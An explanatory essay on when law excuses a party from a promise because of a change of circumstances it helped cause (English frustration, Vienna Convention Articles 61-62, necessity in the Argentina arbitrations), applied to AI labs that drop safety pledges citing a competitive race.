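# Self-induced change of circumstances and AI labs that cite a race they helped start

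## What does it mean to be released by a change you caused?

Treaty law and contract law sometimes release a party from a promise because circumstances have changed. Both restrict or refuse that release when the party asking for it caused all or part of the change, which lawyers then call self-induced. Branches of law differ on how much a party must have contributed to the change to lose the excuse.

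The same question now arises about AI labs. Labs have made public pledges about their own conduct and later weakened or dropped some of them, citing competition. None of these pledges is a treaty, and few are enforceable contracts, but the legal rules can still serve as a standard for judging the excuse.

Suppose an AI lab publishes a pledge in its first year to stop training stronger models if its safety research falls behind. In its second year, it releases a chatbot that gains users very quickly. Rival developers, some of whom had been holding back similar systems, cut their testing time to release their own products sooner. This starts a race in which each developer speeds up, or spends less on precaution, because others may get ahead. Two years later, the lab's safety research does fall behind, but the lab does not pause. Its managers explain that pausing alone would be pointless because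 the rivals would carry on and take the lead. Even if this explanation is entirely true, the lab helped make it true by releasing the chatbot.

The managers' explanation has a real counterpart. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rest of the invented story matches the real case less closely, because OpenAI, not Anthropic, launched ChatGPT, and it would take evidence to establish how much any one launch sped up the others.

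### What the excuse claims

Someone who breaks a promise is still bound by it and owes the other side performance, money, or at least an apology. A plea of changed circumstances is the larger claim that the duty itself has ended, so not performing it doesn't break the promise.

In English contract law, the equivalent plea is called frustration. *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (Smith, 2019) is a High Court judgment on whether Brexit would end the London lease of the EU's medicines agency. It took the general test from Lord Radcliffe's speech in a 1956 case. Performance must have become "a thing radically different" from what the party undertook, so that the party can fairly protest, "It was not this that I promised to do." Greater expense is not enough to meet this test.

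Smith illustrated the point with some old cases about Edward VII's coronation. People had hired rooms along the route to watch the procession, and when it was called off because the King fell ill, they claimed release. Vaughan Williams, a judge in these cases, compared them with a cab driver who charges extra for a trip to Epsom on Derby Day. If the race is cancelled, the passenger must still pay, because the race was only the passenger's reason for travelling and didn't matter to the driver. Smith's test is the parties' "common purpose". A lab that privately counted on keeping a comfortable lead when it published its pledge seems rather like the passenger, unless its audience also understood the pledge to depend on that lead.

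Two situations are easy to confuse with release. The first is justified breach. As Liberman (2020) notes, philosophers widely accept that a promise creates a real obligation, but one that a more important duty can outweigh. A father who misses a meeting to take his child to hospital does the right thing, but he still owed his attendance and should ring to apologise. The second is a promise that already provides for the event. If a lab's pledge includes a term for the case in which rivals pull ahead, a lab that follows the term is keeping its pledge and needs no excuse.

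Courts and treaty drafters have deliberately kept the excuse narrow. Smith repeated the reason that English judges usually give, which is that frustration ends the contract and discharges both sides, so courts must hold it "within very narrow limits". The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), concluded in 1969, is worded with similar caution. Article 62 is written as a prohibition rather than a right to leave. A state may not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances unless the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. When Hungary cited such a change among its grounds for ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice considered the stability of treaty relations alongside that argument.

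This caution rests on a view of what promises are for. On Owens's account in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, a promise requires the promiser to disregard some considerations, but not all, when deciding whether to keep it. If two friends have agreed to go on holiday and one suffers a moderately serious injury just before they leave, the injured friend should consider his health. But if any change in the balance of reasons were enough to release him, the promise would exclude nothing, and the other friend could not safely book a hotel. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw the same danger in the view that every promise binds only while the material circumstances stay substantially the same. He wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that this principle "very much impairs the theoretical definiteness of the duty".

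### Profiting from one's own wrong

An older principle applies when the promiser caused the change. *No advantage in case of own unlawful acts*, an entry in Trans-Lex, a collection of commercial-law principles at the University of Cologne, states that "A party may not derive an advantage from its own unlawful acts" and bases this rule on good faith. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts but reaches a similar result in another way. *In the wrong* (Sefton and Radley-Gardner, 2011) treats the rule as one of what an English judge called "piecemeal solutions to demonstrated problems of unfairness".

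In a Philippine case decided in 1916 and reproduced by the online law library Lawphil, a tenant had failed to pay his rent for July 1914. His lease required a tenant in default to leave at once, so he argued that his own default had ended the lease and freed him to go. The court rejected this argument because, unless a contract expressly provides otherwise, general principles of law stop a party from "taking advantage of his own wrong".

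Almost any reason for the principle will dispose of that tenant. The reasons pull apart in harder cases, and the invented lab is one.

The most obvious reason is fairness to the other party. The landlord had done nothing, and would have lost his rent through the tenant's conduct. This argument applies whether the promiser acted from malice or carelessness. In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V* (Bingham, 1990), a carrier had agreed to move a drilling rig on one of two barges. The barge it meant to use sank some months before the move, and the carrier claimed the right to cancel under a clause covering perils of the sea and much else. The court had to decide what would follow if the carrier's own negligence had sunk the barge. Bingham refused to read the clause as letting one side cancel "at no cost to itself", whatever the customer stood to lose, over an event that reasonable care would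 have prevented.

Another concern is that if self-made excuses worked, anyone who regretted a promise could arrange a way out of it. In *Exculpation as Inculpation*, Christopher (2017) describes an extreme case from criminal law, in which a man taunts his enemy into attacking him so that he can kill the enemy in self-defence. The predominant approach in criminal law is to refuse him the defence, but Christopher reports that most theorists would rather allow it and then punish him for contriving the situation. This concern applies fully only to someone who wanted the excuse, and it would be odd to suppose that the invented lab launched a chatbot to escape its pledge. It still applies in a weaker form, because a lab has one more reason to take care if it knows that a reckless launch may later deprive it of an excuse.

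The theorists' approach contains a serious objection to the whole principle. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, argues that a person's culpability should be assessed separately at each moment of acting, so someone can be blameless for a later act and still blameworthy for an earlier one. On this view, "you started it" is a complaint about the lab's launch and leaves open whether the lab was wrong to drop its pledge. The objection is somewhat weaker for promises. The man who taunts his enemy has not promised to keep the peace, whereas the lab had already made its pledge when it launched. If a promise includes some duty not to wreck the conditions for keeping it, the launch and the dropping of the pledge are harder to judge separately. Whether a given pledge included such a duty depends on its wording and on what people could reasonably take it to mean.

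The remaining reason is that a party should bear the risks it controls, since it can reduce them and the other side cannot. Bingham observed that the events in the carrier's clause, such as wars, canal closures and congested harbours, pointed to things "beyond the direct or indirect control" of the carrier. He added that the customer could easily insure the rig against damage, but could much less readily insure against the carrier's walking away. A digest of the same case, *Lauritzen A/A v Wijsmuller BV*, describes a frustrating event as one that the parties do not control "and for which they are therefore not responsible". A lab decides when to launch and how much publicity to seek, but not what its rivals do next, so control counts partly against the lab and partly for it.

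Only the Latin maxim behind the Trans-Lex entry, and rules modelled on it, require a wrong in the strict sense. Releasing a popular product is not normally unlawful, so a principle limited to unlawful acts would be unlikely to apply to the invented lab. Yet the launch would still have been the lab's decision, and the public would be no better off.

### Breach, contribution and choice

Legal systems differ on whether you can be released by a change you caused, but three tests cover most of their approaches. The example of a petrol shortage in a village distinguishes the tests.

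Nina has promised to drive her neighbour to a clinic across town on Monday and to an airport two hours away on Thursday. On Saturday she writes to the village message group that the only filling station is running low. This is true, and she has never promised to keep quiet. By evening everyone has filled up, and the fuel that would have lasted until the next delivery is gone. Nina has enough left in her car for the clinic but not for the airport. On Sunday she uses it to visit a friend, then tells her neighbour that both lifts are off because of the shortage. This example assumes that a shortage can, in principle, excuse someone from giving a promised lift.

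The **breach test** bars release only if the change resulted from the party's breach of an obligation. Nina broke no obligation by writing to the group, so the test does not bar her release on either day. Any complaint from the neighbour that there was fuel for Monday is irrelevant to this test. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention uses the same test, and Article 61 applies it to a treaty that has become impossible to perform. The breach can be of the treaty itself or of any other international obligation owed to another party to the treaty. If Nina had promised her neighbour, on some other occasion, to keep the news about the pumps to herself, she would lose her excuse for both lifts.

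Under the **contribution test**, a party loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the situation, whether or not it broke a rule. Nina's message set off the rush, so she still owes both lifts, or two taxis. The other villagers chose to fill their tanks, which may reduce her share of the responsibility, but she can lose the plea without being solely responsible. International law has a similar rule for necessity, a state's plea that it had to break an obligation to escape a grave peril.

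The **choice test** bars release if the party's own voluntary decision, rather than the outside event, stopped performance. Nina had enough fuel to drive to the clinic but used it on a visit, so she still owes Monday's lift. The test excuses her from Thursday's lift because she couldn't have reached the airport whatever she did on Sunday. English judges apply a similar rule when they require that frustration not be due to the "act or election" of the party relying on it. Their rule is broader because it covers acts as well as elections and also requires the absence of blame or fault. A strict judge might therefore hold the message against Nina as well as the drive.

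Under the breach test, the hypothetical lab's release depends on whether the launch violated anything the lab owed to the people it made the pledge to. Under the contribution test, it depends on how much of the race the launch caused. The choice test is awkward for the lab because faster rivals do not physically prevent anyone from pausing. The managers looked at the race and decided that a pause was not worth what the lab would lose.

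### Borrowing the law without a court

One reason to apply legal tests to pledges that no court may enforce is that ordinary moral opinion doesn't settle when a change of circumstances releases someone from a promise. Sidgwick thought nearly everyone would agree that when circumstances alter greatly, the person who received the promise ought to release the one who made it. If that person refuses, Sidgwick found no settled answer. Some would say the promise binds in all cases, and others that the change has removed the obligation. Judges had to decide actual disputes involving tenants and shipowners, so they had to say what sort of causal role defeats the excuse and give reasons that would hold for the next case. Because the rules came from disputes over barges and leases, neither the labs nor their critics could shape them to suit themselves.

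The analogy is weakest on the question of who received the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we owe promissory obligations only to the people we made the promise to. A lab's pledge may address the public, its own staff, or legislators considering regulation. It is often hard to name anyone who could accept the pledge, complain if the lab breaks it, or release the lab from it. Sidgwick's nearest case is a promise to someone who has died or cannot be reached. Nobody can grant a release, so people guess what that person would have wanted. Sidgwick warned that the obligation then becomes very vague and that opinions diverge widely. When a pledge is made to the public, the lab usually does the guessing, and it has an interest in the answer.

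A lab's pledge also has no agreed text. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, and the states that draw it up must adopt its wording and fix a definitive version. A lab can publish a new version of its pledge when it likes. It also drafts the pledge alone, and the other party may not have known that it was a party, so it is difficult to apply a rule about the circumstances on which both parties based their consent.

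The last gap is that no outside body judges a lab's claim that circumstances have changed. A state that wants to leave a treaty on those grounds must notify the other parties and give its reasons. Except in cases of special urgency, it must then wait at least three months for objections. If a dispute is still unsettled a year after an objection, either side can take it to a conciliation commission. A lab can drop a voluntary pledge without any comparable procedure, announcing the change and the reason for it in one blog post. People who doubt the reason can do little except remember it when the lab makes its next pledge.

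## When does treaty law refuse a state that caused the change?

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention uses the breach test, so a state that changed the circumstances lawfully can be refused only under the article's other conditions. The rule's drafters considered a broader version and rejected it.

### What a state must show

Lawyers long called the plea *rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "while things stand as they are", and explained it as a tacit condition in every treaty without an end date. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the Convention, dropped the name and replaced the tacit condition with an objective rule. According to the 1966 commentary in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, most parties never think about a possible change of circumstances, so the tacit condition is a fiction that invites abuse. The Commission kept the plea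 in some form because a state bound by an outdated, burdensome treaty might otherwise act outside the law if its partner refused any revision.

An example from the Commission's debates shows how the conditions work. Schwelb (1969), in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances*, reports that Bartoš, the Yugoslav member, imagined an agricultural country that industrialises and then wants to leave trade treaties that both sides made with its farming economy in mind. To fill in the details, suppose one treaty obliges the country to admit its partner's machinery duty-free for fifty years in return for a market for its grain. Twenty years later the country has its own machine factories, which cannot survive the imports.

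The country must identify a circumstance that existed when it made the treaty, here an economy without a machine industry, and show that this has changed fundamentally. The parties must not have foreseen the change, so the plea fails if the two governments expected the grain earnings to pay for factories. Read literally, Article 62 restricts only pleas based on unforeseen changes, so a state could rely freely on a change that everyone expected. Schwelb calls this a drafting flaw, since the commentary clearly requires the change to be unforeseen.

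The old circumstance must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The farming country's private assumption that it would never build machines is not enough. The Commission accepted that general changes outside a treaty could count, but only if they altered something on which the parties had based their agreement.

Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Italy's delegate at the 1968 session of the Vienna conference praised this as the new idea in the article. The farming country has some difficulty meeting this condition, because it still has to admit machines duty-free, as it did in the first year, and the main difference is that admitting them now does it more harm. It would have to argue that exposing its own industry to foreign competition is a different obligation from admitting goods that nobody at home made.

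The Dutch delegate complained that nobody could be certain what terms such as "fundamental", "essential basis" and "radically" meant. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who had prepared the Commission's drafts as its Special Rapporteur, replied by quoting an English judge who had said it was almost impossible to find words that would state such a rule in advance of any possible controversy.

### Breach as the only bar

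Even if the farming country meets all these conditions, its partner can object that the country industrialised by choice, through its own loans, schools and subsidies. Under paragraph 2(b) of Article 62, this objection succeeds only if the change is "the result of a breach by the party invoking it".

The country cannot plead the change if it sheltered its new factories behind duties that the trade treaty prohibited, or if it built them by copying designs in breach of a separate patent agreement with the same partner. But paragraph 2(b) does not apply if the country broke only a promise to a state outside the trade treaty, or broke no promise at all. This is true even if it planned the change for decades and carried it out alone.

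It is less clear how much a breach must have contributed to the change. The factories may have resulted partly from the illegal duties, partly from high world prices and partly from the partner's own investors. Article 62 requires the change to be the result of the breach, but does not specify how much the breach must have contributed when there were also other causes.

One way to widen the exclusion is to count more conduct as a breach. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, includes the Article 26 duty to perform a treaty in good faith among the relevant obligations, and concludes that the party relying on a change must not have caused it. A duty of good faith can't support a rule that broad. It rules out destroying the basis of a treaty in order to escape it, but a government that causes such a change by building factories to make its people richer may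 be acting in good faith.

Other articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* expressly prohibit undermining a treaty. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. Under Article 72, parties that have suspended a treaty must not obstruct its resumption. Neither duty covers a treaty in ordinary operation, so anyone arguing that paragraph 2(b) covers lawful conduct has to rely on the general principle of good faith.

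Article 61 deals with treaties that have become impossible to perform because an indispensable object has permanently disappeared. The Commission had in mind an island that sinks, a river that dries up or a dam that is destroyed. Paragraph 2 contains almost the same exclusion for breach as Article 62. The exclusion matters more in Article 61 because that article has no conditions about foresight or the basis of consent, which might otherwise stop a state that had destroyed the object itself. If a state carelessly lets its own dam collapse, it can plead impossibility unless it owed another party a duty to look after the dam, which a well-drafted treaty about a dam would include.

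### How breach replaced contribution

Waldock's first proposal, in 1963, was much wider. It would have barred a state from relying on a change "caused, or substantially contributed to, by the acts or omissions" of that state. The farming country would have failed this contribution test.

Schwelb records two objections. Elias, the Nigerian member, feared that the clause would bring the theory of contributory negligence, already difficult in domestic law, into disputes between states. Bartoš argued that a state should sometimes be able to rely on a change it had made, and gave his own industrialising country as an example. Schwelb thought Bartoš's objection was more substantial. Elias was worried about the difficulty of measuring each side's share of the blame, which domestic courts do every day in cases between careless drivers. Bartoš was questioning whether the rule is right at all, because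 it would hold a country to obsolete terms for having developed its economy.

The Commission's 1963 draft contained no exclusion for self-induced change, and some governments asked for one. Israel wanted to bar a plea of impossibility when the state's own breach had caused the impossibility. Pakistan wanted to bar it when the state had deliberately caused the change, and to make that state restore the earlier situation and perform the treaty. In his fifth report, published by the International Law Commission (1966), Waldock found Israel's wording "more correct" and adopted it.

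Each wording denies the plea to some governments that could use it under the other. A government that wrecks a treaty through a careless breach loses the plea only under Israel's wording, while one that changes the circumstances on purpose, but lawfully, loses it only under Pakistan's. The farming country changed its circumstances on purpose and lawfully, so Waldock's choice of Israel's wording helped it.

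The Commission's final draft of 1966 included the breach exclusion in draft article 59, on changed circumstances, but not in draft article 58, on impossibility. The Commission explained in its commentary that the general principle against profiting from one's own wrong applied to every ground for ending a treaty, whether or not the text mentioned it. It stated the exclusion expressly for changed circumstances because a breach, or a series of breaches, was particularly likely to produce such a change. On a Dutch initiative, the Vienna conference then added the exclusion to the article on impossibility, by 30 votes to 10 with 40 abstentions. To match, the delegates changed draft article 59 to cover breach of an obligation owed to "any other party" instead of "the other parties".

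The Commission cited the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 *Chorzów Factory* judgment as authority for the general principle. Germany was claiming compensation for a nitrate factory that Poland had taken over in Upper Silesia, and Poland objected that the owners should have gone to another tribunal. The Court answered that a party cannot complain that its opponent failed to use a remedy if the party's own illegal act prevented the opponent from using it. Obstructing one opponent differs from changing circumstances in the wider world. But the Court's reasoning depended on an illegal act, so it supports the breach exclusion better than it would have supported Waldock's first version.

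A government's change of policy is a harder case because it is clearly self-induced but usually lawful. Waldock had also proposed an express rule that a state could not rely on a change in its own policies. Ago, the Italian member, agreed that there would be no use in concluding treaties if a new policy could end them. Other members raised the case of alliances, which a radical political realignment might make unacceptable to both sides. The Commission left the rule out and trusted the conditions in paragraph 1 to prevent abuse. A state that pleads its own change of policy will therefore usually lose because the old policy was not an essential basis of both parties' consent, rather than because the state made the change itself.

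Some states have relied on changes they made themselves. Kulaga describes how Poland in 2001 cited its own 1997 constitution as a fundamental change affecting seven bilateral treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation. Cambodia and Mongolia accepted the claim, while Laos, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not object. Cuba agreed that its treaty had ended but gave other reasons. The Polish case is weak evidence that such a claim can succeed, since little was at stake and parties can always end a treaty by consent. Ecuador's Constitutional Court made a similar argument against an investment treaty with Chile, but the president eventually relied on the treaty's withdrawal clause.

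### Hungary and the Danube dams

The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) applied both articles to Hungary's attempt to leave its dam treaty with Czechoslovakia. The two states had agreed to build dams and locks together for electricity, flood control and better navigation. Hungary suspended its share of the works in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and later abandoned them. Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme that diverted the river on its own territory. In 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. It argued impossibility and changed circumstances, along with necessity, which has its own rule for states that contributed to the situation.

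Hungary argued that performance had become impossible because the treaty's indispensable object, a joint investment that both states were to run in a way compatible with protecting the environment, had permanently disappeared. The International Court of Justice did not decide whether such an arrangement could be an "object" under Article 61. It found that the arrangement had not definitively ended, because the treaty still allowed the parties to adjust the project by negotiation. The Court added that if joint operation was no longer possible, this was originally because Hungary had not carried out most of the works it owed, and that Hungary could not rely on an impossibility resulting from its own breach.

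Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river had also damaged the joint project, and the International Court of Justice held that both states had broken their obligations. Hungary's plea still failed because Hungary had abandoned the works first. Hungary also argued that the diversion was a breach entitling it to end the treaty. The Court rejected this argument, citing the passage from *Chorzów Factory*. Czechoslovakia had diverted the river in response to Hungary's earlier breach, so Hungary could not rely on the diversion to end the treaty.

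The plea of changed circumstances failed on other grounds. Hungary cited the political upheaval since 1977, the project's declining economic prospects, advances in environmental knowledge and new environmental law. According to Kulaga, the Court held that the old political conditions and economic system were too loosely linked to a joint investment programme to have been an essential basis of consent, and that lower profits had not radically transformed the parties' duties. The Court did not accept that the environmental developments had been "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had in any case allowed the parties to take account of them. It concluded that it should allow the plea only in exceptional cases.

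The Court therefore did not need to ask who had caused these changes. Hungary had made some of them itself, by replacing one-party rule and the planned economy. Those changes did not breach a treaty about dams, so the wording of paragraph 2(b) would not have barred Hungary's plea. The judgment is consistent with that reading but does not confirm it, because the Court never reached the paragraph.

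Kulaga sees a tension in the conditions that defeated Hungary's plea. A state must show that the old circumstances were tied to the treaty's purpose, but if the treaty makes that tie too explicit, it suggests that the parties foresaw a change. He thinks this leaves little room for the plea to succeed. Because so few pleas get past paragraph 1, courts have rarely had to work out what paragraph 2(b) means.

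### A change with many authors

Nearly every state has contributed to climate change, and some lawyers have proposed citing it under Article 62 to escape the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets foreign energy investors bring claims against governments before arbitral tribunals. By late 2022 France, Germany and five other European states had announced plans to leave the treaty. Its sunset clause protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws, but a successful plea under Article 62 might let a state avoid that clause too.

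In *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, the Energy Charter Secretariat warned states that the plea was available only in exceptional circumstances. It listed the conditions in paragraph 1 and quoted the Court's remark about environmental developments in the Danube case. Raza Ali replied in *VCLT's Article 62*, an article for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. He conceded that negotiators in the early 1990s could have foreseen climate change, since the UN's climate panel had already published its first report, but argued that they could not have foreseen investors using the treaty to deter climate laws. The first claim came only in 2001. Two companies later claimed more than €2 billion from the Netherlands over its decision to phase out fossil fuels, and Ali argued that the threat of such claims is enough to make governments retreat.

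Paragraph 1 is a serious obstacle to this argument. Ali reasons that the old circumstances were essential because better-informed negotiators would probably have written a different treaty. That reasoning could apply to almost any treaty a state regrets. He also says that protecting fossil fuels threatens states' existence, but Kulaga reads the Convention as rejecting the view that a threat to a state's vital interests is enough by itself.

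Neither Ali nor the Secretariat mentions paragraph 2(b), although every state that might use the plea has emitted greenhouse gases. They could hardly have avoided the subject under Waldock's original wording, which would have required a large industrial emitter to show that its contribution was not substantial. Under the final wording, an opponent would have to identify emissions that breached an obligation owed to another party to the Energy Charter Treaty, then show that the change resulted from that breach, even though most of the warming came from other states or from lawful emissions.

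The exclusion could apply more directly to the change that Ali describes, the investors' use of the treaty. If a tribunal finds that a government broke the treaty by cancelling a project, the compensation the government owes results from its own breach. A plea based on the cost of such awards might therefore fail under paragraph 2(b). A government that gave up a lawful climate measure because it feared a claim would not have broken the treaty, so the paragraph would not bar its plea.

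## How much contribution is enough to lose a plea of necessity?

Under the contribution test, a state can lose the plea of necessity by contributing to the emergency, even if it broke no rule in doing so. The International Law Commission explained that the contribution must be substantial. Arbitrators judging the same economic crisis in Argentina then reached opposite results.

The plea belongs to the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The Commission completed its articles on the subject in 2001, and the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints them with the official commentary and extracts from later decisions. The articles are not a treaty, although courts and tribunals often apply them as if they were.

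### An excuse that lasts as long as the danger

Hungary pleaded necessity to justify ending its treaty about the Danube dams. The International Court of Justice held that necessity cannot end a treaty, even when the plea succeeds. The treaty may lie "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to comply revives as soon as the emergency ends.

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, finds the same idea in an older dispute between France and Venezuela. The umpire excused Venezuela from paying a French railway company while Venezuela's treasury was empty or could cover only the war budget. Venezuela still owed the money and had to pay when it could. A state that recovers gradually must perform as much of the obligation as it can at each stage.

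Necessity gives a state less than a plea of changed circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which can end a treaty for good. The same facts may support both pleas, but having foreseen the danger counts against a state under Article 62 and does not stop it from pleading necessity. If the state lawfully helped cause the danger, that can defeat a plea of necessity but does not trigger the breach exclusion in Article 62.

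A government that ruined its economy by lawful means might therefore lose the temporary excuse of necessity but still be free to argue for permanent release under Article 62. Most such arguments fail the article's other conditions, so this result is less odd than it looks.

A lab that pleaded necessity for breaking a pledge to pause would likewise be claiming a temporary excuse, not a release from the pledge. It would have to comply with the pledge again when the danger passed.

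### "Contributed to" and "due to"

For a plea of necessity to succeed under Article 25, breaking the obligation must have been the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation itself excludes necessity or, under paragraph 2(b), if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

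Two related excuses are worded more leniently than necessity. Force majeure, in Article 23, applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible, as when a storm drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. Distress, in Article 24, applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in his care, as when a captain takes a sinking ship into a closed port. A state loses either excuse only if the situation is "due" to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors.

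The Commission explained that merely contributing to the situation does not defeat a plea of force majeure. A state that helped cause the event by doing something it would, in hindsight, have done differently can still rely on the plea if it acted in good faith and its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen.

Burundi failed even this standard in a 1991 arbitration. It had shut a Libyan company out of the management of a holding company the two countries shared, then argued that the Libyans' participation had become impossible. The tribunal answered that Burundi's unilateral decision had caused the impossibility. Burundi would have failed the choice test too, since no outside event had stopped it from performing.

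The Commission chose the different wording deliberately. Its 1980 drafts denied all three excuses to any state that "has contributed" to the situation. By 2001 it had relaxed this rule for force majeure and distress but kept it for necessity, which it thought "needs to be more narrowly confined". The pilot in the storm has no choice and the captain has one only in theory, but a government that pleads necessity has compared two interests and decided which to sacrifice.

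The commentary narrows the gap between necessity and force majeure again. For necessity, the state's contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", and for force majeure its role must also be substantial. The clearest remaining difference is that the Commission made an allowance for good faith in force majeure and did not repeat it for necessity. If Nina could not have expected her message about the petrol pumps to start a rush, that allowance might save her plea of force majeure under Article 23, but she could not rely on it for necessity under Article 25.

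The Commission cited Hungary's conduct as an example of a disqualifying contribution. According to the United Nations extracts, the Court found that the environmental dangers Hungary cited in 1989 were neither sufficiently established nor imminent, and that Hungary could have responded to them without abandoning the works. The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had "helped, by act or omission" to bring the situation about.

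The Court inferred this from Hungary's conduct. Hungary knew about the environmental risks when it made the treaty. It later slowed its share of the works, partly for environmental reasons. After the science had advanced considerably, Hungary asked to speed the works up, then suspended them shortly afterwards.

Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, objects that the Court never made clear how these facts met its standard. "Helped" also sounds like a lower threshold than "substantial". Since the plea had already failed on other grounds, the Court did not have to decide how much help would defeat it.

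### One crisis, opposite findings

Argentina's economy shrank by nearly 20 per cent between 1998 and 2002. The government responded with emergency measures that changed the rules for foreign investors, many of them in utilities, and the investors brought claims under investment treaties. Argentina pleaded necessity under Article 25. Against American investors it also relied on Article XI of its 1991 treaty with the United States, which allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security. A separate panel of arbitrators heard each case, so several panels had to decide whether Argentina had contributed to the same crisis.

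The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) found that Argentina's crisis had both domestic and international causes. It traced the domestic causes to an earlier crisis in the 1980s and to government policies in the 1990s, and held that those policies and their shortcomings had "significantly contributed" to the crisis. Foreign causes had worsened the crisis but did not exempt Argentina. The tribunal noted that no single administration had caused the crisis, so it was counting the policies of successive governments against the state as a whole. It quoted the Commission's threshold, but Manton points out that it did not explain how it concluded that Argentina's share was large enough.

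In *LG&E* (2006), another tribunal applied the same treaty to the same crisis and excused Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It relied on Article XI and used Article 25 as support. In *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, Reinisch (2006) asked whether this split between the two tribunals was unnecessary.

The *LG&E* tribunal found "no serious evidence in the record" that Argentina had contributed to its crisis. It reasoned that the investors had not proved contribution, and that the government had shown that it wanted to reduce the severity of the crisis by every means available. The second reason is weak, because a government can work hard to end a crisis that it caused. The first depends on the investors having the burden of proof, but Manton argues that a state pleading a defence must normally establish all its conditions, including non-contribution.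 The side with the burden is likely to lose when nobody can reliably measure how much a government contributed to a recession.

In 2007, the *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals reasoned in almost the same words. Each found that the crisis had internal and external causes, and concluded that "to an extent" Argentina had therefore made a substantial contribution. As Manton observes, this doesn't follow. Mixed causes show only that Argentina contributed something, not that its contribution was substantial. The *Enron* tribunal relied heavily on the investors' expert, an economist who blamed misguided policies going back to the 1990s.

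A committee annulled the *Enron* award in 2010. Such committees do not rehear a case, but they can set an award aside for a few serious defects. The committee found one of these, a manifest excess of powers, because the tribunal had failed to apply the law. It had adopted an economist's account of what caused the crisis without working out what Article 25 required.

The committee also described what the tribunal had left undecided. On the most literal reading of paragraph 2(b), any causal link, however small, defeats the plea, even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result. If the paragraph instead requires fault, a tribunal must decide whether the state must have acted deliberately or whether recklessness or negligence is enough.

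The other annulment decisions did less to clarify contribution. A committee had annulled the *Sempra* award a month earlier, over the tribunal's handling of Article XI. The committee that reviewed *CMS* in 2007 criticised the tribunal's reading of the rule on compensation but left its finding on contribution in place.

### Vulnerability, fault and foresight

Most of the later tribunals also decided against Argentina. In *Suez* (2010), the arbitrators stressed that the article uses the word "contribute", not "cause" or "create". They listed Argentina's contributions as excessive public spending, poor tax collection, a slow response to early signs of trouble, too little effort to develop exports, and political infighting. They also found it surprising that other countries had not suffered equally if global factors alone were to blame. Manton replies that Argentina had never claimed that it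 played no part. The *EDF* tribunal (2012) relied on little more than a newspaper column in which a former president conceded that the country had contributed.

The *National Grid* tribunal (2008) found it enough that Argentina's policies had "created a fertile ground for the crisis to develop". This treats making a country vulnerable to a later crisis as contributing to it. The tribunal added that Argentina's conduct during the crisis had made the effects worse, which Diamond describes as unique among these cases.

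The tribunal in *Impregilo* (2011) held that a state need not have intended an emergency to have contributed to it, because "well-intended but ill-conceived policies" can also count. If paragraph 2(b) required intent, tribunals would have to ascribe underhand motives to a government, or to several successive governments. The majority found that a long failure of fiscal discipline had left Argentina unable to cope with shocks from abroad.

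One of the arbitrators, Brigitte Stern, disagreed. She disagreed again in *El Paso*, decided the same year, and asked whether the United States should answer for the worldwide sub-prime crisis because its securities regulator had not watched the banks closely enough. She called economics a "complicated art" and pointed out that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had supported Argentina's policies.

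The IMF's support had already helped Argentina in *Continental* (2008). The tribunal applied Article XI rather than Article 25, but still considered whether Argentina's own conduct should bar its defence. It held that the conduct should not, because the IMF and much of the international community had backed Argentina's policies at the time. Manton reads this as a test of whether the state acted reasonably, even if it contributed to the crisis.

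*Urbaser* (2016) applied a similar idea under Article 25 itself. On Diamond's account, the tribunal would have barred Argentina's plea only if the state had aimed its actions at what became the emergency or must have known that its policies would lead to it. The tribunal accepted that years of policy had left the country vulnerable, but not that this had caused the emergency. Nothing in the state's earlier investment decisions pointed to a recognisable threat on that scale. By Diamond's count, *Urbaser* and *LG&E* were the only awards to find that Argentina satisfied paragraph 2(b).

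The tribunals in *National Grid* and *Urbaser* both thought that Argentina had weakened its own defences against the crisis, but they disagreed about more than the evidence. The *National Grid* tribunal held this weakness against Argentina because the crisis grew out of it, while the *Urbaser* tribunal asked what Argentina could have foreseen when it chose its policies.

### Does the bar swallow the excuse?

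Diamond quotes the international lawyer Robert Sloane as saying that it will be a "rare case in which the invoking state has not contributed" to some extent. Governments set budgets, regulate banks and run hospitals, so most national emergencies will partly reflect their earlier decisions. Diamond argues that the non-contribution condition becomes virtually impossible to satisfy in a pandemic, partly because a tribunal might treat any breach of the state's international obligations as prima facie evidence that the state had contributed.

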